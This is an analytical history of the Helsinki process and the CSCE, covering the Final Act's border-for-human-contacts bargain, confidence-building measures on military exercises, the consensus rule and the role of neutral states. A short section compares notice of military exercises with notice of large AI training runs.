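# The Helsinki Process, the Stockholm Confidence-Building Measures and What They Suggest for a Standing Forum on AI

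## Europe's blocs, common security and the forum in outline

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) was a series of meetings between the two sides of the Cold War and the neutral states between them. It opened in Helsinki in July 1973, after preparatory talks that began the previous November. Nearly every state in Europe took part (Albania stayed away), along with the United States and Canada. On 1 August 1975 the leaders of 35 states signed its best-known agreement, the Helsinki Final Act, in which, roughly, the West accepted Europe's existing borders and the East promised easier contact between people. The conference became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) in 1995 and now has 57 participating States. The conference matters for AI policy mainly because governments that deeply distrusted each other agreed to announce in advance the military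 activities that frightened their neighbours.

### Two alliances, two Germanys

Around 1970 two military alliances faced each other across the middle of Europe. NATO joined the United States and Canada to most of Western Europe, and the Warsaw Pact joined the Soviet Union to the communist states of Eastern Europe. The line between them ran through Germany. The victors of 1945 had divided the country and never signed a peace treaty with it, so there were two German states, and West Berlin lay inside the eastern one. Poland's western border, along the Oder and Neisse rivers, rested on a wartime arrangement that West Germany had not accepted. Several countries, including Sweden, Switzerland, Austria, Finland and Yugoslavia, belonged to neither alliance.

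The Soviet Union was the first to want a conference. *The Helsinki Process* (Fry 1993) traces the idea to February 1954, when the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed a fifty-year security treaty among European states, with the United States only as an observer. The Western powers saw the treaty as a replacement for NATO and refused. They refused again in 1955, when Molotov included the United States but did not offer to reunify Germany through free elections. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev revived the proposal in 1966, and NATO was becoming more open to talks when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968.

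The Warsaw Pact asked again for a conference in March 1969, and this time NATO agreed in principle, on condition that the two German states reach a working arrangement and that access to Berlin improve. West Germany signed treaties with the Soviet Union and Poland in 1970, and the four powers that occupied Berlin agreed on access to the city in 1971. In May 1972 the United States agreed to come to the conference and the Soviet Union agreed to join talks on cutting forces in Central Europe, a trade that neither much liked. The two German states signed a treaty shortly after the preparatory talks opened.

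None of these agreements moved a single division.

### When an exercise looks like a mobilisation

Suppose one alliance brings 40,000 troops close to the border for autumn training. The units need the same fuel, ammunition, bridging equipment and field headquarters that they would need for an attack. Across the border, the other alliance's generals see convoys and hear radio traffic. If they wait and the exercise turns out to be an attack, they lose the first days of a war. If they call up reserves and move forward, and the exercise was only training, the first alliance faces a real mobilisation and has good reason to keep its troops in place or send more. Each side believes it has acted defensively, but both are in more danger than before.

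This is the security dilemma, in which steps a state takes for its own safety make its rivals less safe, and their responses then leave the first state worse off. Uncertainty about the other side's intentions is enough to cause it, even if neither side is an aggressor.

Sometimes, though, one side does intend to attack. In 1968 the communist leaders of Czechoslovakia were loosening censorship and party control, and Moscow responded with threats, backed by what the CIA (2009) calls "military buildups disguised as exercises". Manoeuvres in June and July brought Soviet, East German, Polish and Hungarian troops into the country. They left but stayed near its borders, and returned as an invasion force on the night of 20 August. Radio Prague International's *CIA clearly warned of Warsaw Pact invasion in 1968*, which draws on about 500 documents that the agency released, reports that the CIA warned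 on 2 August that an invasion could come within two weeks. On 20 August the agency linked an emergency meeting of Soviet leaders to an imminent attack, but President Lyndon Johnson rejected that interpretation.

A neighbouring state can wrongly mobilise in response to a training exercise, or it can mistake attack preparations for an exercise. Measures that only reassured states would prevent the first mistake but make the second more likely.

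### Common security

The phrase "common security" is younger than the forum that people now often cite as its model. It comes from the Independent Commission on Disarmament and Security Issues, which the former Swedish prime minister Olof Palme chaired and which adopted its report on 25 April 1982, almost seven years after the Final Act was signed. Its members came from NATO and Warsaw Pact countries, neutral states and the developing world, and sat as private individuals. Five had led governments or been heads of state. SIPRI's *Policies for Common Security* (1985), the proceedings of the Stockholm peace research institute's conference on the idea, quotes the core of it from the Commission's report: "States can no longer seek security at each other's expense".

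Palme (1982), in *Statement by Mr. Olof Palme*, his address to the UN General Assembly that June, argued that nobody can win a nuclear war or keep one limited. A state stays open to nuclear attack however many weapons it acquires, he said, so military superiority cannot make it safe. Its safety therefore depends on what its opponent does, and the two must co-operate to survive, whatever they think of each other's politics. He concluded that states should aim at parity, and that accepting parity commits them to negotiate, since only the parties themselves can say what counts as parity.

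One can accept most of this argument without accepting its conclusion. If neither side can win, perhaps fear of retaliation keeps the peace, and the sensible policy is to maintain the deterrent. The Guardian, in an editorial of 2 August 1975 quoted by Howard (2025), credited the "balance of nuclear terror" with keeping Europe peaceful since 1945, though it hoped that Helsinki would replace that balance with co-operation. Palme's answer to the case for deterrence was that it cannot be made foolproof and that stability based on armaments will not last for ever. The disagreement is about how likely deterrence is to fail over a long period, which no one has a good way of measuring.

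Common security applies better to rivals who fear each other than to a state that simply wants something from its neighbour. Soviet leaders invaded Czechoslovakia for reasons other than fear of a Czechoslovak attack. Palme extended the idea to the Middle East and to border wars in poorer countries, but the premise that both sides would perish together is much weaker there.

The CSCE was also not a straightforward application of the doctrine of common security, because the Final Act came about through linkage, the practice of making agreement on one subject depend on agreement on another. Palme wanted to abolish linkage because he thought arms talks needed continuity and should not serve as a reward for good behaviour.

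### Knowing what the tanks are doing

The Palme Commission also proposed removing battlefield nuclear weapons from a zone in central Europe. Critics replied that armies could quickly bring the weapons back. Palme granted that this was probably true but defended the zone as a confidence-building measure that would reduce the pressure to use such weapons early in a conflict.

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step, such as announcing a military exercise, that lets others check that an activity is not a threat. An arms limit, such as a treaty that caps each side at 1,000 tanks, still leaves both sides free to mass all their tanks at the border. A rule that states must announce large exercises does not reduce the number of tanks, but it means neighbours know which concentrations to expect. Much of the rule's value is that, once states routinely give notice, a large movement without notice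 is a warning.

Darilek (1998), in *East–West Confidence-Building*, describes the theory as a chain in which openness about military activity reduces suspicion, less suspicion means fewer miscalculations, and fewer miscalculations make war less likely. He adds that few people expected the early measures to get far along that chain. They mostly required states to give information in advance, with no means of verifying it, and critics soon asked what would happen if a government announced an exercise, even invited observers, and then attacked. Notice can create false confidence, and Darilek judges that the first generation of measures had no solution to this problem. The inspections that states agreed in Stockholm in 1986 were an attempt to solve it.

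The boundary between CBMs and arms limits was disputed. NATO's *Draft Study on Confidence Building Measures* (1979), a confidential paper since declassified, defines CBMs broadly enough to include constraints on military activity as well as openness about it. At the CSCE, however, the allies deliberately left constraints out and made sure that no proposal would interfere with their plans to reinforce Europe. The Warsaw Pact never accepted the distinction. NATO's aims were also more political than military. It wanted something concrete in a security text that otherwise consisted of declarations, and it hoped to strengthen the independence of the East European and some neutral states. Accounts differ on who pushed hardest for the measures. The NATO paper presents them as an allied decision of 1972, while Darilek says that neither superpower really welcomed them and that the neutral and non-aligned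 states championed them.

### Promises short of a treaty

The Final Act is politically binding but is not a treaty. Governments made its promises at the highest level, though parliaments did not have to ratify it and no court can enforce it. Fry notes that it contains no terms for withdrawal and no procedure for renegotiation. The signatories instead undertook to keep meeting and to discuss how each of them was carrying it out.

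The states made a firmer commitment on exercises than on other troop movements. They wrote that they "will" notify one another of exercises of more than 25,000 troops, though on a voluntary basis. They wrote only that they "may", at their own discretion, give notice of major troop movements outside exercises.

The record reflects that difference. According to a NATO paper from early 1979, the Warsaw Pact had given notice of all nine of its exercises above the threshold, and the Western allies of all thirteen of theirs. Nobody had notified any major troop movements. The paper is fairly strong evidence that the Warsaw Pact complied on exercises, since NATO had every reason to look for breaches. The same paper harshly criticises the parts that the text left to goodwill. Eastern notices gave little information, and observers at Warsaw Pact exercises often got a few hours, poor briefings and a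 staged demonstration. Wolfgang Richter, a retired German colonel who served at his country's mission to the OSCE, writes in an article for the organisation that states notified 72 large manoeuvres between 1975 and 1986, and that observers attended 47 of them, under narrow restrictions. He calls this limited and selective implementation.

"Politically binding" therefore does not mean "optional". The Stockholm measures of 1986 also rested on a political commitment, but they were obligatory, and states had no right to refuse an inspection.

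### The forum from 1972 to 2026

Most of the early dates below come from Fry's chronology. The dates of the first negotiation come from the opening lines of the Final Act, Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (1975). For the latest years, the Austrian news site Vindobona reported on the OSCE's troubles in *OSCE Ministerial Council in Vienna* (2025) and *Agreement Reached Just Before the Summit* (2026). The OSCE (2026) announced the opening of the Lugano meeting, and Report's *OSCE chairmanship deadlock threatens organization's future, Cassis says* (2026) covers the press conference that evening.

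| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 22 November 1972 | Preparatory talks open in Helsinki | Fry |
| 3 July 1973 | The CSCE opens in Helsinki | Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe |
| 18 September 1973 to 21 July 1975 | Diplomats negotiate in Geneva | Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe |
| 1 August 1975 | Leaders of 35 states sign the Final Act in Helsinki | Fry |
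| October 1977 to March 1978 | First follow-up meeting, Belgrade | Fry |
| November 1980 to September 1983 | Second follow-up meeting, Madrid | Fry |
| January 1984 to September 1986 | Stockholm conference, which ends with the Stockholm Document | Fry |
| November 1986 to January 1989 | Third follow-up meeting, Vienna | Fry |
| 1990 | First Vienna Document, successor to the Stockholm Document | OSCE |
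| November 1990 | Paris summit adopts the Charter of Paris for a New Europe | Howard |
| 1995 | The CSCE becomes the OSCE | Howard |
| 2011 | Latest revision of the Vienna Document | OSCE |
| 2021 | Last regular budget before a five-year deadlock | Vindobona |
| 2022 | Russia launches its full-scale invasion of Ukraine | Howard |
| December 2025 | Ministers meet in Vienna in the Final Act's fiftieth-anniversary year | Vindobona |
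| March 2026 | States break the budget deadlock | Vindobona |
| 3 December 2026 | Ministers meet in Lugano, with no agreed chair for 2027 | OSCE, Report |

### Training runs and FLOP

The AI counterpart of a large military exercise would be the training run. An AI model that writes text or software consists of a very large set of numbers, and a training run is the computation that finds them. Chips pass data through the model, measure how far its output falls from the target, adjust the numbers slightly and repeat. For the largest models, this takes many thousands of chips and lasts weeks or months.

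The size of a run is usually measured by its total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The total is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each performs per second and by the length of the run in seconds. For example, 10,000 chips that each sustain 10^15 operations per second for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) perform 8.64 × 10^25 FLOP. A compute threshold is a total above which a rule applies, much as the Helsinki rule on exercises applied above 25,000 troops.

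A government that learns its competitor has begun a training run several times larger than any before may not know whether the result will be a better commercial assistant or a system that is very good at breaking into the government's own networks. Even the developer may not know, since developers learn much of what a model can do only by testing it. The cautious response is to start a larger run at home and spend less time on tests, which gives the competitor a reason to hurry in turn. Notice of a run's size, dates and purpose might reduce some of this uncertainty. It would reveal much less about what the finished model could do, because FLOP measure the computation used in training, and a state could report a run's size and dates accurately while lying about its purpose.

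## The Helsinki Final Act: borders exchanged for human contacts

The rule on announcing exercises takes up a few paragraphs of the Final Act, which is about sixty pages long. Most of the document covers other matters, including borders, trade, family visits, visas and the sale of foreign newspapers. The Soviet government wanted the provisions on borders. It disliked those on families and newspapers but accepted them, largely in exchange for the ones on borders.

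### What the governments wanted

Fry lists three Soviet aims: to gain influence in Western Europe through a security structure outside both alliances, to have other states accept the borders and governments that the Second World War had left in Eastern Europe, and to have some control over their allies' dealings with the West. Eastern Europe needed trade and technology that the stagnant Soviet economy could not supply, and going without might cause unrest. Warren Zimmermann, an American ambassador whom Fry treats as an authority on the conference, believed that Brezhnev took a calculated risk by letting the East Europeans turn to the West, but only within a framework that the conference had set.

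Polish officials wanted the conference to secure recognition of Poland's western border and of East Germany, and they resisted any agenda that drifted towards tourism and culture. In a 1969 document quoted in Bürgisser and Zala's *Geneva, Helsinki, and the Making of the CSCE* (2026), an edition of diplomatic papers from fifteen countries, they called the conference "a convenient tool" for their policy.

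In December 1969, NATO ministers made a counter-demand for "freer movement of people, ideas and information". West European governments cared about this more than the Americans did. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser and later secretary of state, was ready to trade a strong position at the conference for Soviet concessions on subjects he thought more important, such as arms. West German leaders wanted to reunite families divided by the German border and to keep reunification of the country possible.

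Western governments meant to concede as little as they could on borders. According to the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE)* (1975), a US briefing paper written a week before the Helsinki summit, they made clear that accepting the inviolability of frontiers would not formally recognize existing frontiers or imply that they could never move. West Germany had already called Europe's frontiers inviolable in its 1970 treaty with the Soviet Union, but Soviet leaders could still gain the signatures of the other participating states, including the United States, at a summit.

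### Ten principles of equal weight

The Final Act opens with a declaration of ten principles for relations between states, drawn largely from United Nations texts. The CSCE's *Final Act* (1975) sets them out in this order:

| Principle | What the states undertake |
|---|---|
| I. Sovereign equality | To respect each other's right to choose a political system, laws, alliances or neutrality |
| II. Refraining from the threat or use of force | To accept no consideration as a justification for force |
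| III. Inviolability of frontiers | Not to assault each other's frontiers, or demand or seize each other's territory |
| IV. Territorial integrity | Not to occupy each other's territory, or recognise such an occupation as legal |
| V. Peaceful settlement of disputes | To use negotiation, mediation, arbitration or other peaceful means |
| VI. Non-intervention in internal affairs | To refrain from armed intervention, coercion and help for terrorism or violent overthrow |
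| VII. Respect for human rights | To respect freedom of thought, conscience, religion and belief, among other rights |
| VIII. Self-determination of peoples | To respect the right of peoples to decide their political status without outside interference |
| IX. Co-operation among states | To develop co-operation as equals |
| X. Good faith | To fulfil obligations under international law, and to "pay due regard to and implement" the Final Act |

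Soviet leaders had come to the conference mainly for Principle III, which bars states from attacking one another's frontiers or seizing territory across them. On its own, the principle leaves open whether two neighbours may change their border by agreement, and West German diplomats spent much of the conference on that question.

The nine members of the European Community considered it a major success that human rights got a principle of their own. In the last lines of that principle, the states confirm the individual's right "to know and act upon his rights and duties". Citizens in Moscow and Prague soon formed groups to exercise that right.

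Soviet diplomats could answer complaints under Principle VII by citing Principle VI and calling the complaints interference. The drafters tried to prevent either side from ranking the principles by stating that all ten are "of primary significance" and that states are to interpret each one in the light of the others. This leaves a government no basis for claiming that non-intervention comes first, but it does not settle what happens when two principles seem to conflict. On the wording alone, the Western view that such complaints are not intervention looks stronger. The examples under Principle VI are armed force, coercion and support for violent subversion, and a speech about a prisoner is none of these. But the principle also covers "indirect" intervention in domestic affairs, which gave the Soviet objection some support.

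The meaning of human rights was also open to dispute. The negotiators borrowed from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and so included economic, social and cultural rights as well as civil and political ones. Americans tended to mean civil and political rights by the phrase, while East European delegates usually meant economic, social and cultural rights and attacked the West over them.

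### The clause on peaceful change

West German officials saw a danger in Principle III from the start. In a letter connected with the 1970 treaty, their government had declared its aim of a peaceful Europe in which the German people could reunite by free choice. If every state in the conference declared all frontiers inviolable and added nothing, Soviet lawyers could argue that the line between the two Germanys was permanent. *A State of Peace in Europe*, Hakkarainen's archival history of West German policy, finds that this worry completely overshadowed the rest of the security talks for the West Germans. Egon Bahr, an adviser to Chancellor Willy Brandt, told Kissinger in April 1973 that West Germany would not take part in the conference without an acceptable text on borders.

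West Germany wanted a sentence stating that frontiers could change peacefully, and nearly got one that worked against it. On 5 April 1974 the subcommittee on principles, under pressure to produce results, recorded such a sentence on a separate sheet without deciding which principle it belonged to. It allowed states to change borders "only in accordance with international law through peaceful means and by agreement". West Germany could have accepted this as a qualification of Principle III, but on its own it read as a restriction. It also seemed to set three separate tests. Even if two states agreed on a change and nobody used force, a Soviet lawyer might still object that the change broke international law, citing Principle III.

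The West German delegation recorded a reservation the same day. When Hans-Dietrich Genscher, the new foreign minister, raised the matter that June, Kissinger told him that nobody had supported the reservation and that reopening an agreed text was serious. Genscher replied that no West German government could sign a document that failed to address peaceful change clearly. The Americans, British and French came to accept his position. In Moscow a few weeks later, Kissinger improvised a new version that put "international law" at the front and dropped "only", and the US delegation presented it in Geneva as an American proposal.

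The two sides exchanged drafts for months. West German lawyers worked out that the earlier international law appeared in the sentence, the better for them and the worse for the Soviet Union. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, once handed over a wording that he later called false. In February 1975 he dropped the word "only", which left a disagreement about punctuation. His text allowed frontiers to be "changed in accordance with international law, by peaceful means and by agreement", which could still be read as setting three conditions. A comma after "changed" would turn the legal phrase into an aside, so that a peaceful change accepted by both sides would be lawful as such. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on these talks describes American diplomats remarking that the commas had moved, and the Soviet deputy foreign minister insisting that they were where they should be.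 Within two weeks the Soviet government accepted the extra comma.

Under the final wording, states may have their frontiers "changed, in accordance with international law, by peaceful means and by agreement". West Germany and its European partners would have preferred to put this sentence in Principle III, as a qualification to the inviolability of frontiers, but the Soviet side refused. It appears instead in Principle I, on sovereign equality, among the ordinary powers of a sovereign state and immediately before the right to join or stay out of alliances. Soviet leaders thus kept the principle on frontiers free of exceptions, and West Germany got a positive statement that frontiers could be changed peacefully.

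Kissinger thought these details "totally ridiculous", understandably, since no court would ever rule on the comma and the Soviet army kept Germany divided. But the clause let a West German government sign the Final Act without giving up its claim to reunification by agreement. Hakkarainen describes it as a small back door left open for German unity, which seems about right.

### The three baskets

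The negotiators called each group of subjects a "basket". Basket I covers security. It contains the ten principles and the voluntary rules on announcing military exercises. The states replaced those rules with much stricter ones in Stockholm. Basket I also contains a Swiss plan for settling disputes, but the states agreed only to hold a meeting of experts on it.

Basket II covers trade, industry, science, technology and the environment. The states promise, among other things, to publish more economic statistics, to help foreign firms find offices and hotel rooms, and to co-operate on electricity supply, container transport and water pollution. The Soviet side had pushed hard for this basket but gained little on tariffs. The states merely "recognize the beneficial effects which can result" from most-favoured-nation treatment, which means giving a trading partner the same low tariffs as anyone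 else. US officials preferred to pursue trade policy elsewhere and made sure nothing in the text conflicted with the American trade law of 1974.

Basket III covers human contacts, information, culture and education. Its most useful passages deal with administrative procedure. A government that refuses a family's application to reunite will reconsider it at reasonably short intervals, and will charge for the renewed application only if it succeeds. Applying will not change the legal position of the applicant or the applicant's relatives. A state that expels an accredited journalist must give the reasons. For someone in East Germany waiting to join a husband in Hamburg, these provisions could matter more than Principle VII, because it was clear whether an official had followed them.

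Elsewhere the commitments are loosely worded. Governments "intend" to ease travel and "make it their aim" to let information circulate. *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XXXIX*, the published American record, lists Western aims in this basket, including an end to the jamming of foreign radio stations. In the Final Act the states only note that radio broadcasting has expanded and hope that this will continue, without mentioning jamming. In July 1975 the leaders of the nine European Community countries publicly regretted that they had not achieved more on freedom of movement.

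The Soviet delegation had wanted a preamble that made all human contacts subject to state sovereignty, non-interference and each country's own laws, which would have cancelled the provisions that followed. The final text of Basket III instead refers to the ten principles in general. Principle I includes each state's right to determine its own laws, but Principle X requires states using this right to "pay due regard to and implement" the Final Act. A Soviet official could therefore cite domestic law when refusing a visa, and a Western diplomat could cite Principle X in reply.

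### Linkage under the consensus rule

The conference decided by consensus, meaning that a text passed only if no state objected. Neither the text on borders nor the one on human contacts would have passed alone. As an illustration with invented figures, a border text might be worth +3 to the East and −1 to the West, a text on human contacts −1 to the East and +3 to the West, and no agreement 0 to both. Each side would then reject one of the texts on its own, but both would accept the two together, which are worth +2 to each.

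| Text | Value to East | Value to West | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borders alone | +3 | −1 | The West objects |
| Human contacts alone | −1 | +3 | The East objects |
| Both together | +2 | +2 | Nobody objects |

The order of decisions matters as much as the total. If the conference adopts the border text first, on the understanding that human contacts will follow, the East already has its +3. Agreeing to human contacts would then reduce that to +2, so the East has a reason to object, which would leave the West at −1. A Western government that expects this will block the border text. The bargain therefore works best if both texts become final at the same time.

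The negotiators managed this exchange in several ways. The preparatory talks ended in June 1973 with an agreed agenda. The conference had to deal with everything on it and nothing else, so neither side could quietly drop a subject. In Geneva, more than 400 delegates then worked in parallel committees, one for each basket, and in their subcommittees. While some diplomats redrafted the sentence on peaceful change, others drafted rules on visas. When a subcommittee reached a wording, it registered the text provisionally, often with brackets around phrases still in dispute. Soviet negotiators provisionally accepted a text on family visits in this way. A full second reading was to follow, and the West refused to begin it for the principles until the peaceful-change clause was settled.

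Western governments could also withhold the closing summit that Brezhnev badly wanted. He pressed for it from early 1973 and complained repeatedly of delay. The United States and its allies answered that they would decide whether heads of government would attend once the Geneva talks had produced satisfactory results. They agreed on the date only in the summer of 1975, when the remaining disputes were resolved.

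Neither East nor West acted as a single bloc, and the Western side was less firm than the table suggests. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt, who had succeeded Brandt earlier that year, told Brezhnev in October 1974 that peaceful change was his country's one vital interest at the conference. In private he added that he had instructed his delegation to do no more in Basket III. After the negotiators settled the text on family reunification in December, French officials expected little West German help in pressing for further concessions. The consensus rule partly made up for this, because a single dissatisfied state could hold up the conclusion. France still had cultural aims, and neutral diplomats did much of the work of finding compromises.

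### Collecting one half

Because both sides signed at the same time, neither had to commit first, but signing did not ensure that both would keep their commitments. The West fulfilled much of its side of the exchange by signing, since accepting the borders was mainly a matter of words. The East had to allow visas, newspapers and family visits over years, case by case, through officials who were used to refusing them.

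If the East delivers a share *f* of the human contacts it promised, then in the figures above it gets 3 − *f* and the West gets 3*f* − 1. With full delivery, each gets 2. If the East delivers nothing, it gets 3 and the West gets −1, which is the outcome the West would have vetoed. The West gains only if it receives more than a third of what it was promised.

Soviet leaders may have expected *f* to be small. John Maresca, an American negotiator whom Fry cites, thought that the Soviet side made its concessions on human rights partly because the Western diplomats were so junior. The Soviets apparently concluded that Western governments would soon forget what such people had agreed. This is one negotiator's guess about his opponents' reasoning, but it would help to explain why the Soviet Union signed a text that later caused it so much trouble. The West could also withhold things, since Basket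 II left it free to do very little about trade.

The Final Act sets no penalty for breaking these commitments. Instead, it provides for a follow-up meeting at which states would hold a "thorough exchange of views" on how they were carrying out the text. States had disagreed on the number and standing of such meetings. Bahr wanted a permanent body in West Berlin. The European Community governments rejected a general political body in early 1974 and preferred to wait three or four years before considering what was needed. The neutral states wanted a binding commitment to continue. The compromise was one meeting in Belgrade in 1977, which would decide on any others.

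A review can change a state's incentive to default if exposure harms it. Let *c* be the East's loss from being shown to have delivered nothing, with a proportionally smaller loss for partial default. If the East delivers a fraction *f* of what it promised, its payoff is 3 − *f* − *c*(1 − *f*). It gains by delivering more only if *c* is greater than 1, meaning that exposure must hurt it more than granting the visas does.

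### Belgrade and Madrid

Before the Belgrade review meeting opened in October 1977, the Soviet and Czechoslovak authorities arrested people who were monitoring how their governments carried out the Final Act. They knew the review was coming, but the embarrassment they expected from it was clearly too small to change their behaviour, at least in controlling dissent.

The United States used the Belgrade meeting to demand more on human rights. In 1976 Congress had set up a commission to track compliance with the Final Act, against the wishes of President Gerald Ford's administration, and his successor Jimmy Carter made human rights central to his foreign policy. Arthur Goldberg, Carter's ambassador in Belgrade, named individual victims and the governments responsible. His Soviet counterpart, Yuli Vorontsov, called this interference in internal affairs and warned that it could break up the meeting.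 After five months of argument, the delegations agreed on a thin concluding document. Rudolf Bindschedler, who led the Swiss delegation, judged the result 1 per cent success and 99 per cent failure.

Fry takes a kinder view, judging that the standard of accountability Goldberg set served the process well in the long run. He was an American writing in 1993, after the Soviet Union was gone. Many European delegates in 1977 thought the American approach naive or selfish, because they had more to lose if the talks collapsed. Fry also reports that Soviet negotiators found it very hard to concede anything in public, so the attention that made breaking existing commitments embarrassing also made new agreements harder to reach.

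The next review, in Madrid, lasted from November 1980 to September 1983. By the time the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, most Western delegations had come to accept the practice of naming victims. In the three years after the Madrid meeting, the states met in Stockholm on military measures, in Ottawa on human rights and in Bern on human contacts, so both halves of the 1975 exchange stayed under negotiation.

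The reviews let governments repeatedly question another state, in front of 34 delegations, about a visa it had refused or a prisoner it was holding. They never compelled a state to issue a visa or release a prisoner, and under the consensus rule the next meeting also required the consent of the state being questioned.

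## The consensus rule and the neutral states as brokers

Diplomats wrote the consensus rule before the conference began, at preparatory talks between November 1972 and June 1973 at Dipoli, a conference centre near Helsinki.

### The rules made at Dipoli

Finland had its own reasons for hosting the conference. In 1969 the Soviet Union was pressing it to recognise East Germany, which would have damaged its relations with West Germany. Jaakko Iloniemi, who ran the Finnish political preparations, told OSCE interviewers for *CSCE Testimonies* (2013) that his government took over the Soviet idea of a conference partly to put off that decision. A successful conference would also support Finland's claim to be neutral, which many West Germans doubted.

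Many West European governments suspected that the Finns were reviving a Soviet plan, so the Finns asked for very little. They invited the ambassadors already in Helsinki to what became known as an "ambassadors' tea party", and attending did not commit anyone to a conference. Few of these ambassadors had negotiated among dozens of states, and their ministries soon flew in people who had. The talks were private.

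The *Final Recommendations of the Helsinki Consultations* (1973), which diplomats called the Blue Book, set the CSCE's rules. States would take part in "conditions of full equality" and "outside military alliances". Decisions would pass by consensus, defined as "the absence of any objection expressed by a Representative" that the representative presented as an obstacle to the decision.

The consensus rule is slightly weaker than unanimity, because nobody has to vote in favour. A government that dislikes a text can let it pass, either by staying silent or by having a formal reservation recorded. To stop the text, the government's representative must say openly that the objection is an obstacle, so the other delegations know which government to blame.

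Other rules kept the large states from running the meetings. The chair of each main committee rotated daily in French alphabetical order, starting from a letter drawn by lot, and every working group was open to every state. Changing any of these rules required consensus. The states shared the costs unequally. The six largest contributors, including the United States and the Soviet Union, each paid 8.8 per cent, while Malta paid 0.2 per cent and had the same power to object.

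The alliances remained, and NATO delegations usually settled on a common line in their own caucus. But each government had its own seat and could speak for itself and depart from its bloc's line, as Romania, a member of the Warsaw Pact, did.

### Malta and the Mediterranean clause

Malta, which belonged to neither alliance, argued that Europe could not be secure if the Mediterranean was not. In spring 1975, with the Geneva talks nearly finished, its delegation proposed special links with the Arab world and a gradual withdrawal of Soviet and American forces from the Mediterranean. George Jaeger, an American diplomat in the working group on the subject, describes what followed in ADST's *Negotiating the Helsinki Final Act Soviet Style* (2021), an oral-history extract. East and West disliked the proposal equally, and both assumed Malta was making it for the record. By the end of June the Maltese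 ambassador, Victor Gauci, was warning that his prime minister, Dom Mintoff, would withhold consent to the whole Final Act.

On 10 July Mintoff sent four more ambassadors to Geneva for an evening meeting. Jaeger's Soviet counterpart, Lev Mendelevich, proposed that he insult the Maltese and Jaeger ask him to be more polite, so that the grateful Maltese would make a small concession each time. The Maltese conceded nothing and walked out at one in the morning.

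Kissinger was meeting Gromyko in Geneva the same night. Anatoly Kovalev, the head of the Soviet delegation, argued that the conference should go ahead without Malta. Albert Sherer, his American counterpart, replied that unanimity was so central to the conference that breaking it would push other states to Malta's side, and the Americans kept to the rule.

They then had to find terms that would satisfy Malta. According to State Department records, the Mediterranean text had become part of a package that included the date of the Helsinki summit, so Malta was holding up the event that Brezhnev had wanted for years. Malta would accept the package if the text named "reduction of armed forces in the region" as one purpose of further contacts on the Mediterranean. West Germany planned to pressure Mintoff by telephone but dropped the idea when France, worried about its relations with Arab governments,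 softened its position. On 12 July James Callaghan, the British foreign secretary, told Kissinger that Mintoff "will make something of it, but it means nothing". The NATO caucus accepted Malta's wording unchanged later that day.

Malta had leverage because the other governments badly wanted to avoid a delay in July 1975, but it could win only limited concessions. The other governments could easily accept a phrase because, according to Jaeger, they privately understood that they would never act on it. If Malta had insisted on a timetable for removing warships, Washington and Moscow would probably have preferred to lose the conference. The consensus rule let a small state put its words into the text, but it also encouraged large states to sign words they did not mean.

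Romania, Cyprus and Yugoslavia also had special interests, according to a US briefing paper in the Ford Library. Romania wanted the text to recognise the needs of developing countries. But Malta kept using the threat. NZPA-Reuter's *Maltese threat delays end of East-West talks* reported that, at the end of the Belgrade review meeting in 1978, Gauci said he would veto the next meeting unless the states set up a committee on Mediterranean issues. Malta won a broader brief for a meeting of experts, and diplomats came to speak of a "Malta week" at the end of each negotiation.

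In July 1983 Malta was the last state holding out at Madrid, demanding a special meeting on Mediterranean security. The others feared this would turn into an argument about the Middle East. Fry relates that they decided to hold the closing session with or without Malta, and the Maltese delegation then gave way in return for a seminar on Mediterranean co-operation. Kovalev, who had wanted to cut Malta out in 1975, was again leading the Soviet delegation. Sherer had expected other states to rally to Malta if the majority pressed ahead, but in 1983 none did. The formal rule had not changed, but in practice a state that objected alone and often could not count on the others to wait.

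### Nine states between the blocs

Historian Benjamin Gilde's *Keine neutralen Vermittler* ("Not Neutral Mediators", 2011) counts nine members of the neutral and non-aligned group, or N+N. Finland, Austria, Sweden and Switzerland were neutral, Yugoslavia, Malta and Cyprus were non-aligned, and Liechtenstein and San Marino were very small states outside any alliance. The four neutrals and Yugoslavia did most of the group's work. The Holy See and, until it joined NATO in 1982, Spain were also outside the alliances but did not belong to the group.

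Hosting was their simplest method. It gave both sides somewhere to meet without conceding anything, and it gave the host a stake in the result. In early 1978, for example, the Yugoslav delegation was desperate to keep Belgrade's name from being attached to a failed conference.

The neutral states also ran the informal side of the negotiations. In Geneva, their diplomats became the coordinators for Basket III, on human contacts and information, according to Thomas Fischer's *Neutral Power in the CSCE* (2009). They had no comparable joint role in Basket II, on trade and science.

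Drafting took more skill and usually relied on the non-paper, an unofficial text that a delegation circulates without formally proposing it. Governments can comment on it without committing themselves, and its sponsors can drop it without a public defeat.

Gilde's account of the preparatory meeting in Belgrade in the summer of 1977 illustrates the method. The British and Americans wanted an agenda with separate items for reviewing past conduct, considering new proposals and arranging later meetings. The Soviet delegation wanted a single item, copied word for word from the Final Act, so that the review could be absorbed into general discussion. The N+N kept the Final Act's wording but used dashes to split it into two paragraphs, one looking back and one looking forward, and Soviet diplomats rejected the dashes too.

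The Austrians then circulated an informal text on how to organise the main meeting, with a working group for each basket, although the Soviet delegation had refused to discuss organisation before the agenda. Soviet diplomats hinted in private that they could accept working groups, and the next day Vorontsov proposed his own version, which allowed for them. The N+N went on to negotiate nearly all the important compromises of the preparatory meeting. In the last ten days or so, however, the Spanish delegation and direct talks between East and West settled what remained.

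### Madrid, 1980 to 1983

The next review meeting was due to open in Madrid on 11 November 1980, but nine weeks of preparatory talks had produced no agenda. The Soviet delegation, facing criticism over Afghanistan and the arrest of dissidents, wanted to shorten the review of each state's record. Officials stopped the conference clock just before midnight on the 10th to gain time. The Spanish hosts opened the meeting at a quarter to midnight on the 11th, still without an agenda.

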